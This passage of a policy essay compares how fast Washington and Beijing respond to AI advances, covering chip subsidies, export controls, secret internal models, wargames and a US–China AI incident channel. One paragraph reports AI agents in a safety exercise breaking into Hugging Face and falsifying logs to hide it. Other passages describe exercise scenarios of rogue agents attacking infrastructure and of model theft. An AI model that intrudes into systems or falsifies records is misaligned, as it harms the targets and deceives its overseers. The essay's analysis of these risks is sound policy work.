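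Funding for the plan came slowly. The plan had no budget of its own, and the science ministry first invited applications for research projects under it in October 2018, 15 months after publication, offering about 870 million yuan ($125 million). That is not much faster than an ordinary American budget request, which takes 19 months. The education ministry approved the first undergraduate degrees in AI, at 35 universities, in March 2019, and the first students graduated in 2023. The plan produced more AI graduates, but it did not put China ahead in language models, and ChatGPT surprised Chinese companies more than five years after the plan was published.

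**Huawei's chip.** Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and tightened the restrictions in May and August 2020. Beijing registered a second national chip fund, with 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion), in October 2019. Officials had been raising the money since 2018, so the table's 159 days from listing to registration make Beijing's response look faster than it was.

China helped SMIC, which would later make Huawei's chip, faster than Washington did anything comparable. On 15 May 2020, the day the Commerce Department announced the first of that year's rules, SMIC disclosed that the national fund and a Shanghai fund would put $2.25 billion into its most advanced plant. On 1 June the Shanghai stock exchange accepted SMIC's application to list shares. Trading began 45 days later, and the listing raised about 46 billion yuan ($6.6 billion).

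None of this produced a phone quickly. SMIC's first known 7-nanometre chips shipped around July 2021, 26 months after Huawei's listing, and the Mate 60 Pro took another two years. The sanctions did not set the pace of the engineering. Liang Mong Song, SMIC's co-chief executive, had joined in 2017, before the sanctions. In a December 2020 resignation letter (he stayed), he wrote that development of the 7-nanometre process was already complete.

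It is also hard to say how much the state contributed to the chip. Huawei reported spending about 446 billion yuan on research from 2020 to 2022, more than twice the size of the second fund, although that money also paid for work on other products, such as antennas and car software. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated in 2023 that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion in state support for a network of chip plants. The group's members compete with those plants, but support on roughly that scale is plausible. Huawei had the customers and the designers, and the state took on losses that a private investor would have refused.

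In December 2022, two months after the US imposed new export controls on chips, Reuters reported that Beijing was preparing a support package of more than 1 trillion yuan for its chip industry. No package of that size followed. The government registered its third chip fund on 24 May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), of which six state banks promised about a third. The fund set up two investment arms on the last day of 2024. Their first publicly known investment, in a company that makes equipment for bonding chips, came in September 2025, almost three years after the controls.

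The delay may have occurred partly because the pandemic had drained local budgets and investigators were questioning the people who had run the earlier funds. Disbelief was not a cause, because the controls were published rules that listed what China could not buy.

**ChatGPT.** Baidu, China's leading search company, unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, 106 days after ChatGPT's release. Google opened Bard after 111 days. Both companies already had language models, and both chatbots disappointed people at first. But Baidu could not open its chatbot to everyone until 31 August, because regulators were writing rules for generative AI and wanted to approve the products. In this case the state slowed the response by about five months because it was more concerned about what a chatbot might tell the public than about catching up.

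The Politburo mentioned general AI in April 2023. China set up a 60 billion yuan national AI fund on 17 January 2025, only three days before DeepSeek released R1, so the fund did not contribute to R1's development.

### How much DeepSeek and Moonshot owe the state

No ministry told the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot to build a language model. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng, which funded it without outside investors. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before Washington restricted them in 2022. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. Yang Zhilin started Moonshot in 2023 with money from venture capital firms, and Alibaba invested later.

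The state's contribution is mostly indirect. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had trained and worked only in China. Public universities had taught most of them. Beijing's internet controls also kept ChatGPT out of China, leaving the market to local companies, and state planning helped provide cheap electricity. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, credits Kimi K3 largely to the "talent, infrastructure and the resources" behind it, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Decades of public spending produced some of the infrastructure and many of the engineers, but that spending was not a mobilization against a rival.

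Zhipu (Z.ai) is closer to the popular idea of a state champion. Funds from Beijing, Hangzhou and other cities have invested in it, and Hangzhou put in more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025. Its models have been about as good as those of its privately funded competitors, so state money does not seem to have hurt it or given it a lead.

Government direction can also slow AI development. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that after R1's success, officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, so the company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's only for running the model. DeepSeek's V4 did not appear until April 2026, 15 months after R1. Helping Huawei and catching up with OpenAI were both national priorities, but the push to use Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's effort to catch up.

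The new five-year plan seems to acknowledge part of this. Ben Murphy, a translator at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out in DigiChina's forum that it calls for companies to lead in innovation and gives them more freedom to choose technical routes. The previous plan, from 2021, called for something similar. Murphy reads the repetition as a tacit admission that the problem was getting worse.

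### Plants without chips

Fast action by China's central government encourages waste by local governments. In November 2017 a district of Wuhan backed a new company, HSMC, that promised to make advanced chips with an investment of 128 billion yuan (almost $20 billion). Its founders had no track record in the industry. By the end of 2019 about 15 billion yuan had been invested. The district took the company over in November 2020 and dismissed the staff a few months later, and HSMC never produced a commercial chip. The Wall Street Journal counted at least six large Chinese chip projects that failed in about three years, after receiving at least $2.3 billion, much of it from governments.

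China's planning ministry warned in October 2020 that companies with no experience, technology or talent were rushing into chips, and that anyone who supported such a project would be held responsible. The warning was sensible but came too late for Wuhan, which had backed such a project three years earlier.

Corruption in the national fund took longer to surface, nearly eight years. The first fund opened in September 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. In July 2022 the party's investigators announced that they were looking into its president, Ding Wenwu, and several managers of the firm that ran its investments. They also detained Zhao Weiguo, former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that the fund had backed and that defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence after finding that he had taken about 470 million yuan of state assets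 and caused losses of about 890 million more.

The pattern recurred with data centres during the AI boom. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that Chinese companies and local governments had announced more than 500 data-centre projects in two years. It cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the new computing power was unused. Many centres were in the wrong place or had chips that suited neither training nor everyday use. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

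Kendra Schaefer of Trivium writes in the DigiChina forum that the new plan aims to reduce idle computing capacity. Central planners will take back control over where capacity goes, and a national network will send work to idle data centres. She puts China's use of cloud services at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States, so much of its hardware is scattered among offices that cannot use it fully. China is short of advanced chips, which makes this unused capacity a bigger problem.

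Some projects will fail when a government tries many things at once, and the same system produced the world's largest solar and electric-car industries. In 2025, economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that Chinese industrial policy costs about 4% of GDP a year and lowers the economy's overall productivity by about 1.2%. A government that wants to escape an American embargo may still consider a plant worth having even if half the money spent on it is wasted.

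American governments make similar mistakes. In 2017 Wisconsin promised the electronics maker Foxconn nearly $3 billion in tax credits for a $10 billion factory, and in 2021 the company cut its planned investment to $672 million. But the credits depended on jobs and investment, so the state reduced them to $80 million. Newspapers had also reported the project's troubles from the start. Wuhan, by contrast, had paid before anything worked, and few outsiders knew of the trouble until the money was gone.

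### The plan and the draft rules of 2026

China's legislature passed the current five-year plan on 12 March 2026. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan promises "extraordinary measures" for AI and other advanced fields. Martin Chorzempa writes in the DigiChina forum that it mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. It was the first five-year plan since ChatGPT's release more than 39 months earlier. In August 2025 the State Council had already issued a separate programme to spread AI through the economy, but a five-year planning cycle is even slower to reflect a surprise than the Pentagon's.

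Beijing's public reactions to the strongest American models of 2026 have mostly addressed American accusations. When officials in Washington threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 in July, Chinese officials called the threat "technological bullying", according to DW. There is little public evidence of a Chinese programme responding to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and its hacking ability.

The closest thing to a Chinese mobilization is a proposed export control. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of restricted exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a note from an American law firm, lists techniques for generating malicious code among the proposed bans, and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws among the items needing a licence. A ministry spokesperson warned that "malicious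 entities" might attack infrastructure with such tools, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). American officials saw the same danger in Mythos. But the proposal only restricts exports, so it doesn't help China match an American model or defend against one.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the proposed rule would require a licence for a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten on one of several measures. The largest Chinese training runs use about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the threshold, but Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models meet the parameter threshold. Weights already published would stay unrestricted, which gives companies a reason to release their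 next models before the rule is final.

Exporters had to register any transfer of the listed technologies from the day of the announcement, while the ministries were still considering comments. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. The immediate requirement stopped companies from rushing their exports out, whereas Washington's 30 days' notice in 2023 had let Chinese buyers of chipmaking equipment rush their purchases through.

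The registration duty also covers the sale of a Chinese company's technology to a foreign owner. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Beijing barred its founders from leaving China during a review and then ordered the companies to undo the deal, according to Steptoe. Beijing was much faster than the United States to close a known gap in its own controls. It took about ten months to turn the Manus case into a general requirement, while the United States took 37 months to write an explicit rule on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad.

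### Was the trade-secret draft ready beforehand?

On 26 October, a week after US sanctions over Google's trade secrets, China's commerce ministry published draft rules against foreigners who infringe Chinese trade secrets in a way that harms national interests. National Law Review's *China's Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026) translates all ten articles. Under the draft, the ministry could stop a foreign company's trade with China, block its new investment, keep its staff out and fine it. The ministry could also act against an "actual threat" before any harm occurs.

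There are good reasons to think the ministry started work on the draft before the seven-day period began. The draft rests on a revised Foreign Trade Law, which the legislature passed on 27 December 2025, 303 days earlier. Article 40 of that law, as translated in National Law Review's *China's National People's Congress Releases Foreign Trade Law With IP Chapter* (2025), already lets the ministry cut off trade with foreigners who endanger China's "sovereignty, security, and development interests". The draft applies the same test to trade secrets. A consultation text of the revised law was public in 2024, and Wei's *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (2025) sets the old law beside a draft of September 2025 and the final version. MLex's *China sets 2026 commerce priorities with focus on security, export controls* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the ministry had put stronger laws on foreign matters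 and tighter export controls among its priorities for the year. The wider package of export controls in October began on the 13th, six days before the American sanctions.

However, a competent office could have written this draft in a week. It is very short, and Steptoe notes that many of its penalties mirror those in China's existing sanctions laws, so the drafters could copy them. The draft sets no time limit for investigations, no standard of evidence and no ceiling on fines, which may mean that it was written in haste or simply that the ministry wanted discretion.

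Global Times' *China seeks input on new rules to protect trade secrets* quotes a Chinese professor, Hu Qimu, as saying there is no official indication that the draft was a response to the sanctions. Global Times is a party newspaper, and a ministry would not call its rules retaliation if it wanted them to look like ordinary legal progress. The same paper reports that on 20 October the ministry had threatened "necessary measures" if Washington did not back down.

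Most likely, the legal powers and some sort of outline existed before October, and the sanctions determined when the ministry announced the rules and perhaps what they covered. No public evidence shows when the drafting began. Either way, the seven days cover only the time to an announcement. The ministry took comments until 24 November, and the rules won't be binding until it issues a final text.

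The same government can be very slow to issue an ordinary rule when it isn't responding to a rival and no leader is in a hurry. Its market regulator drafted general rules on trade secrets in 2020 and again in April 2025 (Mak, 2025, *China SAMR Draft Trade Secret Protection Provision 2025*). It issued the final version in February 2026, and the rules took effect on 1 June, more than five years after the first draft. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026), by a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, attributes the rules at least as much to China's own economic development as to foreign demands.

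### Do authoritarian governments act faster?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in the DigiChina forum that China can mobilize quickly because its hierarchy can align legislation, permits and local experiments once it decides that an industry is strategic. Democracies, she says, disperse these powers on purpose. Her example is driverless taxis, which run in more than 20 Chinese cities but only six American ones, although American companies began testing years earlier. She concedes that Chinese regulators often wait until a problem is highly visible and then intervene so hard that they frighten investors.

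The opposing argument is that the more people fear a ruler, the less he can trust what they tell him, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. In *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022), the political scientist Jeremy Wallace describes a Chinese version, in which the leadership judged local officials by a few numbers, such as growth, and officials improved the numbers or falsified them. The idle data centres fit his account well, because local governments had targets for digital construction and met them.

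This argument fits a rival's AI model poorly, because the bad news comes from abroad and anyone can read it. Local officials could not have hidden ChatGPT from Xi. Beijing has more trouble learning whether its own response is working, since everyone who could tell it has a budget or a career at stake. China's chip funds fit this pattern, as leaders accepted the foreign danger at once but took years to find the fraud.

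Hierarchy doesn't remove opposition either. Wallace argues in the forum that the new plan is timid on coal because laying off miners is politically hard "even absent democratic decision making". Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg showed in *Policy Making in China* (1988) that ministries and provinces bargained over large projects for years. Later scholars have used their term "fragmented authoritarianism" for the result. Xi has centralized a great deal since then, but the third chip fund still took longer to arrange than you would expect if he could fund it by decree.

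Chip subsidies are the fairest way to compare China's speed with America's, because both governments wanted more chip factories at home and had to find tens of billions of dollars. Senators introduced the American bill, the CHIPS Act, in June 2020.

| Stage | China's third chip fund | US CHIPS Act |
|---|---|---|
| From start to authorization | 595 days from the October 2022 controls | 790 days from the bill's introduction |
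| From authorization to first known commitment | about 16 months | 16 months to a preliminary award |
| From authorization to first binding award | about 16 months | more than 25 months |

The table probably understates China's advantage in authorization, because it counts the American time from a bill, which is already a proposal, and the Chinese time from the October controls, which were only a reason to make one. Even so, the advantage amounts to months. The American law also came with published conditions for each award, and it created nothing like the third fund's freedom to buy into a company without explaining why.

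None of the four replies tested the Chinese state's power to compel companies to act. Trivium notes that the supply-chain regulations of April 2026 let the state force businesses to produce goods it considers critical in an emergency. If an American laboratory pulled far ahead, Beijing could presumably also order its companies to pool their chips and engineers behind one model, whereas Washington would have to negotiate or pass a law. Pooling would help most if the bottleneck was scattered resources, but very little if it was the chips themselves. Schaefer says China's most advanced chipmaking is now an engineering problem that the state can do little more to speed up.

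## A breakthrough kept secret: exercises, scenarios and plans for a faster reply

Washington could test DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models because the companies released them. If a developer keeps its best model for its own staff, foreign governments have no release date and nothing to test. Secrecy delays the first warning, which adds to the rival's head start before the warning-response gap begins. It also slows assessment after the warning, because any evidence is indirect.

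### How long models stay inside the company

American developers already use new models for weeks before announcing them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document it published with the model, dates first internal use to 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later, and gave it only to selected partners. METR tested an early version in March by agreement with Anthropic, but a Chinese government laboratory could not have tested it at all.

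OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It began releasing the model on 3 September, so Astra existed for at least 27 days before customers had it. On 6 October the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, so outsiders could check the proofs but not the model. The same model had already produced a result that OpenAI announced in September.

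Six weeks is a modest head start. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, 42 days and a full year of secrecy allow growth of

2^(1.4/4) = about 1.3 times

2^(12/4) = 8 times

Anthropic and OpenAI have paying customers, which gives them a reason to release a model soon. A laboratory working for a state might have no such reason. The export licences that China proposed in October for its strongest models could also push its companies towards secrecy.

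### What an outsider could still see

Chips are the easiest input to count because they appear in customs records and suppliers' accounts. But chip purchases show only what a laboratory could do. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. In China, many of the chips that local governments and companies bought during the boom sat idle.

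Power use is a weaker sign than it seems. Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment, from which analysts can estimate how much electricity the site can draw. That works for a new site of several hundred megawatts, but a single training run needs far less. The largest known Chinese runs take about 2 × 10^25 calculations, and an Nvidia H100 manages roughly 4 × 10^14 useful ones a second in training. Such a run therefore takes

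2 × 10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) = about 14 million chip-hours

Over 90 days that is about 6,400 chips. They draw about 9 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. A company could easily hide that power use in a data centre that also serves an online shop.

A hiring spree can be a misleading sign of a breakthrough. In mid-2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million, but its Llama 4 models had disappointed users, so it was behind its rivals when it made the offers. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. A company might do that to guard a breakthrough, or just to stop competitors from poaching its staff.

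In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb, and he was right. The same inference would often fail with AI companies, which withhold their methods to protect sales even when the work isn't military. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it published almost nothing about how it had built the model.

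A burst of unusually skilled cyberattacks might be the first outside evidence of a strong secret model, but the attacker and the model can come from different countries. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude, an American model, to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organizations. Whoever is responsible may also not have intended an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and only on 20 July did OpenAI find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

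Only espionage is likely to reveal how good the model is, through a spy in the laboratory or a copy of the laboratory's internal test results. But employees may believe their own company's exaggerations, and a government that cannot reveal its source will have trouble convincing a legislature, as Eisenhower found with the U-2 photographs.

### What players did in RAND's exercises

The research organization RAND has run a series of two-hour exercises called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term that usually means AI able to match people at every intellectual task. Players usually act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis.

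The exercise that comes closest to simulating a secret breakthrough is Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend that much about every 100 days in 2026.) In the second turn, an American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

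Players had to judge whether the technical claims were true before they could choose a reply. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give laboratories access to classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Others, who worried more about safety, were willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with China.

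In another exercise, Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government cannot tell who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with 50 players in total. Seventeen took part as current or former government officials and the rest as analysts. One run had a single official among its 12 players, while another had only officials.

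Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should then act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, but they found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Uncertainty about further attacks made them more aggressive. In the second turn, set one week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

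The designers chose that week, and nobody has observed how long a real attribution would take. Two Moonshots also gave players a clear report of the rival's plan, budget and deadline, which a real president might never get. RAND did observe how people with relevant experience argued and what they wanted to know first. The exercises cannot measure how fast a government would act, because every session lasts two hours and ends with advice, and no player has to get money from Congress or defend an order in court.

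*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a cabinet. Negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis, and the governments depended on what the AI developer chose to share.

### Two written scenarios

*AI 2027* covers the later stages that RAND's exercises leave out, but all its events are fictional. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the scenario, an American company shows the government an unreleased model that speeds up AI research in February 2027, and Chinese spies steal it the same month. An automated monitor detects the transfer, and the president retaliates with cyberattacks on the Chinese laboratory. The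 attacks do little damage because China has already isolated its computers.

In the scenario, the White House does not grasp how quickly AI is now improving AI until August, and the public learns about the company's most dangerous model in October, from a leaked memo. The government takes about six months to accept the evidence, even though it has seen the model, but at most weeks to retaliate against an obvious theft. These response times are plausible given how past governments behaved, but they are not independent evidence. The authors say about 25 tabletop exercises informed their work, and readers can't tell which dates came from players. Beijing also brings its AI research under state control by mid-2026 in the story, but there was no public sign that this happened.

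*Superintelligence Strategy*, from March 2025, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance will sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage will restrain everyone. States would gather the evidence through spies, hacking and satellites. Leaders would begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and could, in the extreme, bomb data centres.

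The three give no timetable, but their theory requires the threatened state to detect the project, believe the evidence and act before the rival finishes. A project that draws 9 megawatts might finish undetected. Nuclear deterrence has survived slow recognition because a bomb test doesn't prevent the other side from retaliating later, whereas their theory depends on stopping the rival in time.

### Five ways to prepare a reply

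Most proposals try to move work from the crisis to the months before it.

| Proposal | Stage it would shorten | Legal change needed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed triggers | Acceptance and decision | None for a presidential order; a law to bind later presidents | No public American trigger for a foreign model |
| Standby funds and powers | Authorization | An appropriation with a broad purpose and no expiry date | No publicly known fund for this purpose |
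| Mandatory reporting by developers | Detection | A federal law | State laws only: California's in force, New York's from January 2027 |
| Evaluators inside companies | Detection and assessment | None while voluntary | Anthropic and OpenAI made pledges in September |
| US–China incident channel | Assessment | None for the channel; probably a law to make companies report to it | Agreed in September, with no public rules for its use |

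**Triggers.** A trigger is a decision leaders make in advance to take a certain step if certain evidence arrives. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions were back a month later. An American president could similarly order that licences to sell AI chips to a rival lapse 30 days after a finding by the intelligence agencies, unless he renews them. That would prevent a repeat of the Megaspeed case, in which officials left a decision open for 18 months. But officials can't use a benchmark score as the trigger for a model they can't test, so they would have to agree on how much indirect evidence is enough.

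Congress created a small reserve fund for infectious disease outbreaks in its fiscal 2019 funding law. In late January 2020 health officials began using $105 million from it to respond to Covid-19, and the first emergency spending law, for $8.3 billion, came on 6 March. A similar reserve for AI could pay for testing and computing while Congress considered a larger request, which would take 19 months on the ordinary calendar. Lawmakers would give up some control, and the trouble over the Pentagon's loosely described $350 billion request suggests they would keep such a fund small.

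A lack of legal powers is less of a problem, at least for measures against foreigners. Officials can already stop a chip sale by letter. After declaring an emergency, the president can block a foreign company's property. However, the emergency-powers law exempts informational materials, and a court might decide that these include a model's weights.

**Reporting.** American law cannot make a laboratory in Beijing report its secret model to Washington. It can require American developers to report thefts and to disclose how strong their unreleased models are, which the government needs to know to judge whether a rival has overtaken them. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 calculations, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send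 the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. But a state emergency office is not an obvious place to collect evidence for national security, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to itself for less than three months.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see a model in the weeks before its announcement, without waiting for the company to send them a version. Because the scheme is voluntary, each company would set its own terms, including whether evaluators may tell the government what they find. The scheme would help with a rival's secret model only if the rival admitted evaluators too.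 The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, a much smaller step than admitting each other's evaluators.

### The US–China channel

China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that they held the first round shortly before the September summit. On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses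 "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

Neither text obliges a government to disclose a breakthrough. The channel is for incidents, and specialists told VOA what might count as one. Paul Triolo thought a likely case was an autonomous agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

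The channel could still shorten the time needed to assess a secret model's effects. It addresses the question that divided players in Robot Insurgency, which was whether China was attacking or was itself a victim. An early message from Beijing saying that one of its systems had escaped would be valuable if Washington believed it. But the channel works only if both sides answer, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications.

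Progress since then has been mostly verbal. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Two days later the leaders met again in Shenzhen, where they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent then said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that included this. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

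Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline on 20 June 1963 and had it working 71 days later. The AI channel was about that old in early December 2026, so it was not yet unusually late. But the earlier hotline was much simpler, because it connected two leaders and nobody had to define an incident.

### Would a trigger start the crisis?

The main objection to agreed triggers is that a false alarm would set off an escalation nobody had chosen. Suppose a trigger has a 10% chance of firing in a year when the rival has no secret breakthrough. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten such years is

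1 − 0.9^10 = about 65%

Requiring two independent signs, each with the same error rate, cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to 1% and the ten-year chance to about 10%. It also means more missed warnings. If each sign appears in 80% of real cases, both appear in only 64%. The signs are also unlikely to be independent, since one generous state subsidy could raise chip purchases, power use and hiring at the same time.

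A false alarm in 1979 shows what a government can safely do before it is sure. On 9 November, data from a training exercise got into the American air-defence command's live computers, which displayed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him. Within minutes, officers compared the display with data directly from the warning satellites and radars, found no attack and stood down. The prepared steps were quick and reversible, and did not include launching missiles. But they still carried some risk. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, heard about the episode and sent President Carter a worried message.

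Supporters of triggers can therefore reply that the objection is to the step a trigger sets off, not to triggers themselves. A false alarm does little harm if it only releases money for testing or calls a cabinet meeting within 72 hours. Suspending chip sales does more harm but can be reversed, as the 96-day restriction on the H20 showed. Sabotage of a laboratory cannot be undone, so ordering it automatically would be reckless on the sort of evidence available about a secret model. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes agreed steps of escalation partly to prevent such a mistake, but both sides would have to understand them the same way in a crisis.

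Another reply is that leaders without a plan may be more dangerous than leaders with one. RAND's players had no agreed triggers, and some still moved towards aggressive measures when they were uncertain. It would also help if measures expired after 90 days, because officials would then have to justify renewing them. Minuteman production continued long after the evidence for a missile gap had collapsed.

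If Washington publishes the triggers, a rival can stay just below the line or fake the signs to make Washington waste money. Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles had much the same effect. If the triggers stay secret, they cannot deter anyone, and the rival may mistake a routine step for preparation for an attack. One compromise is to publish the mild steps and keep the exact evidence secret. Washington could then use the channel to ask Beijing for an explanation before a suspension took effect. A denial alone would not settle much, as the Admiralty disbelieved Tirpitz's assurance in 1909 even though it was true. Beijing would probably have to let somebody examine the model.
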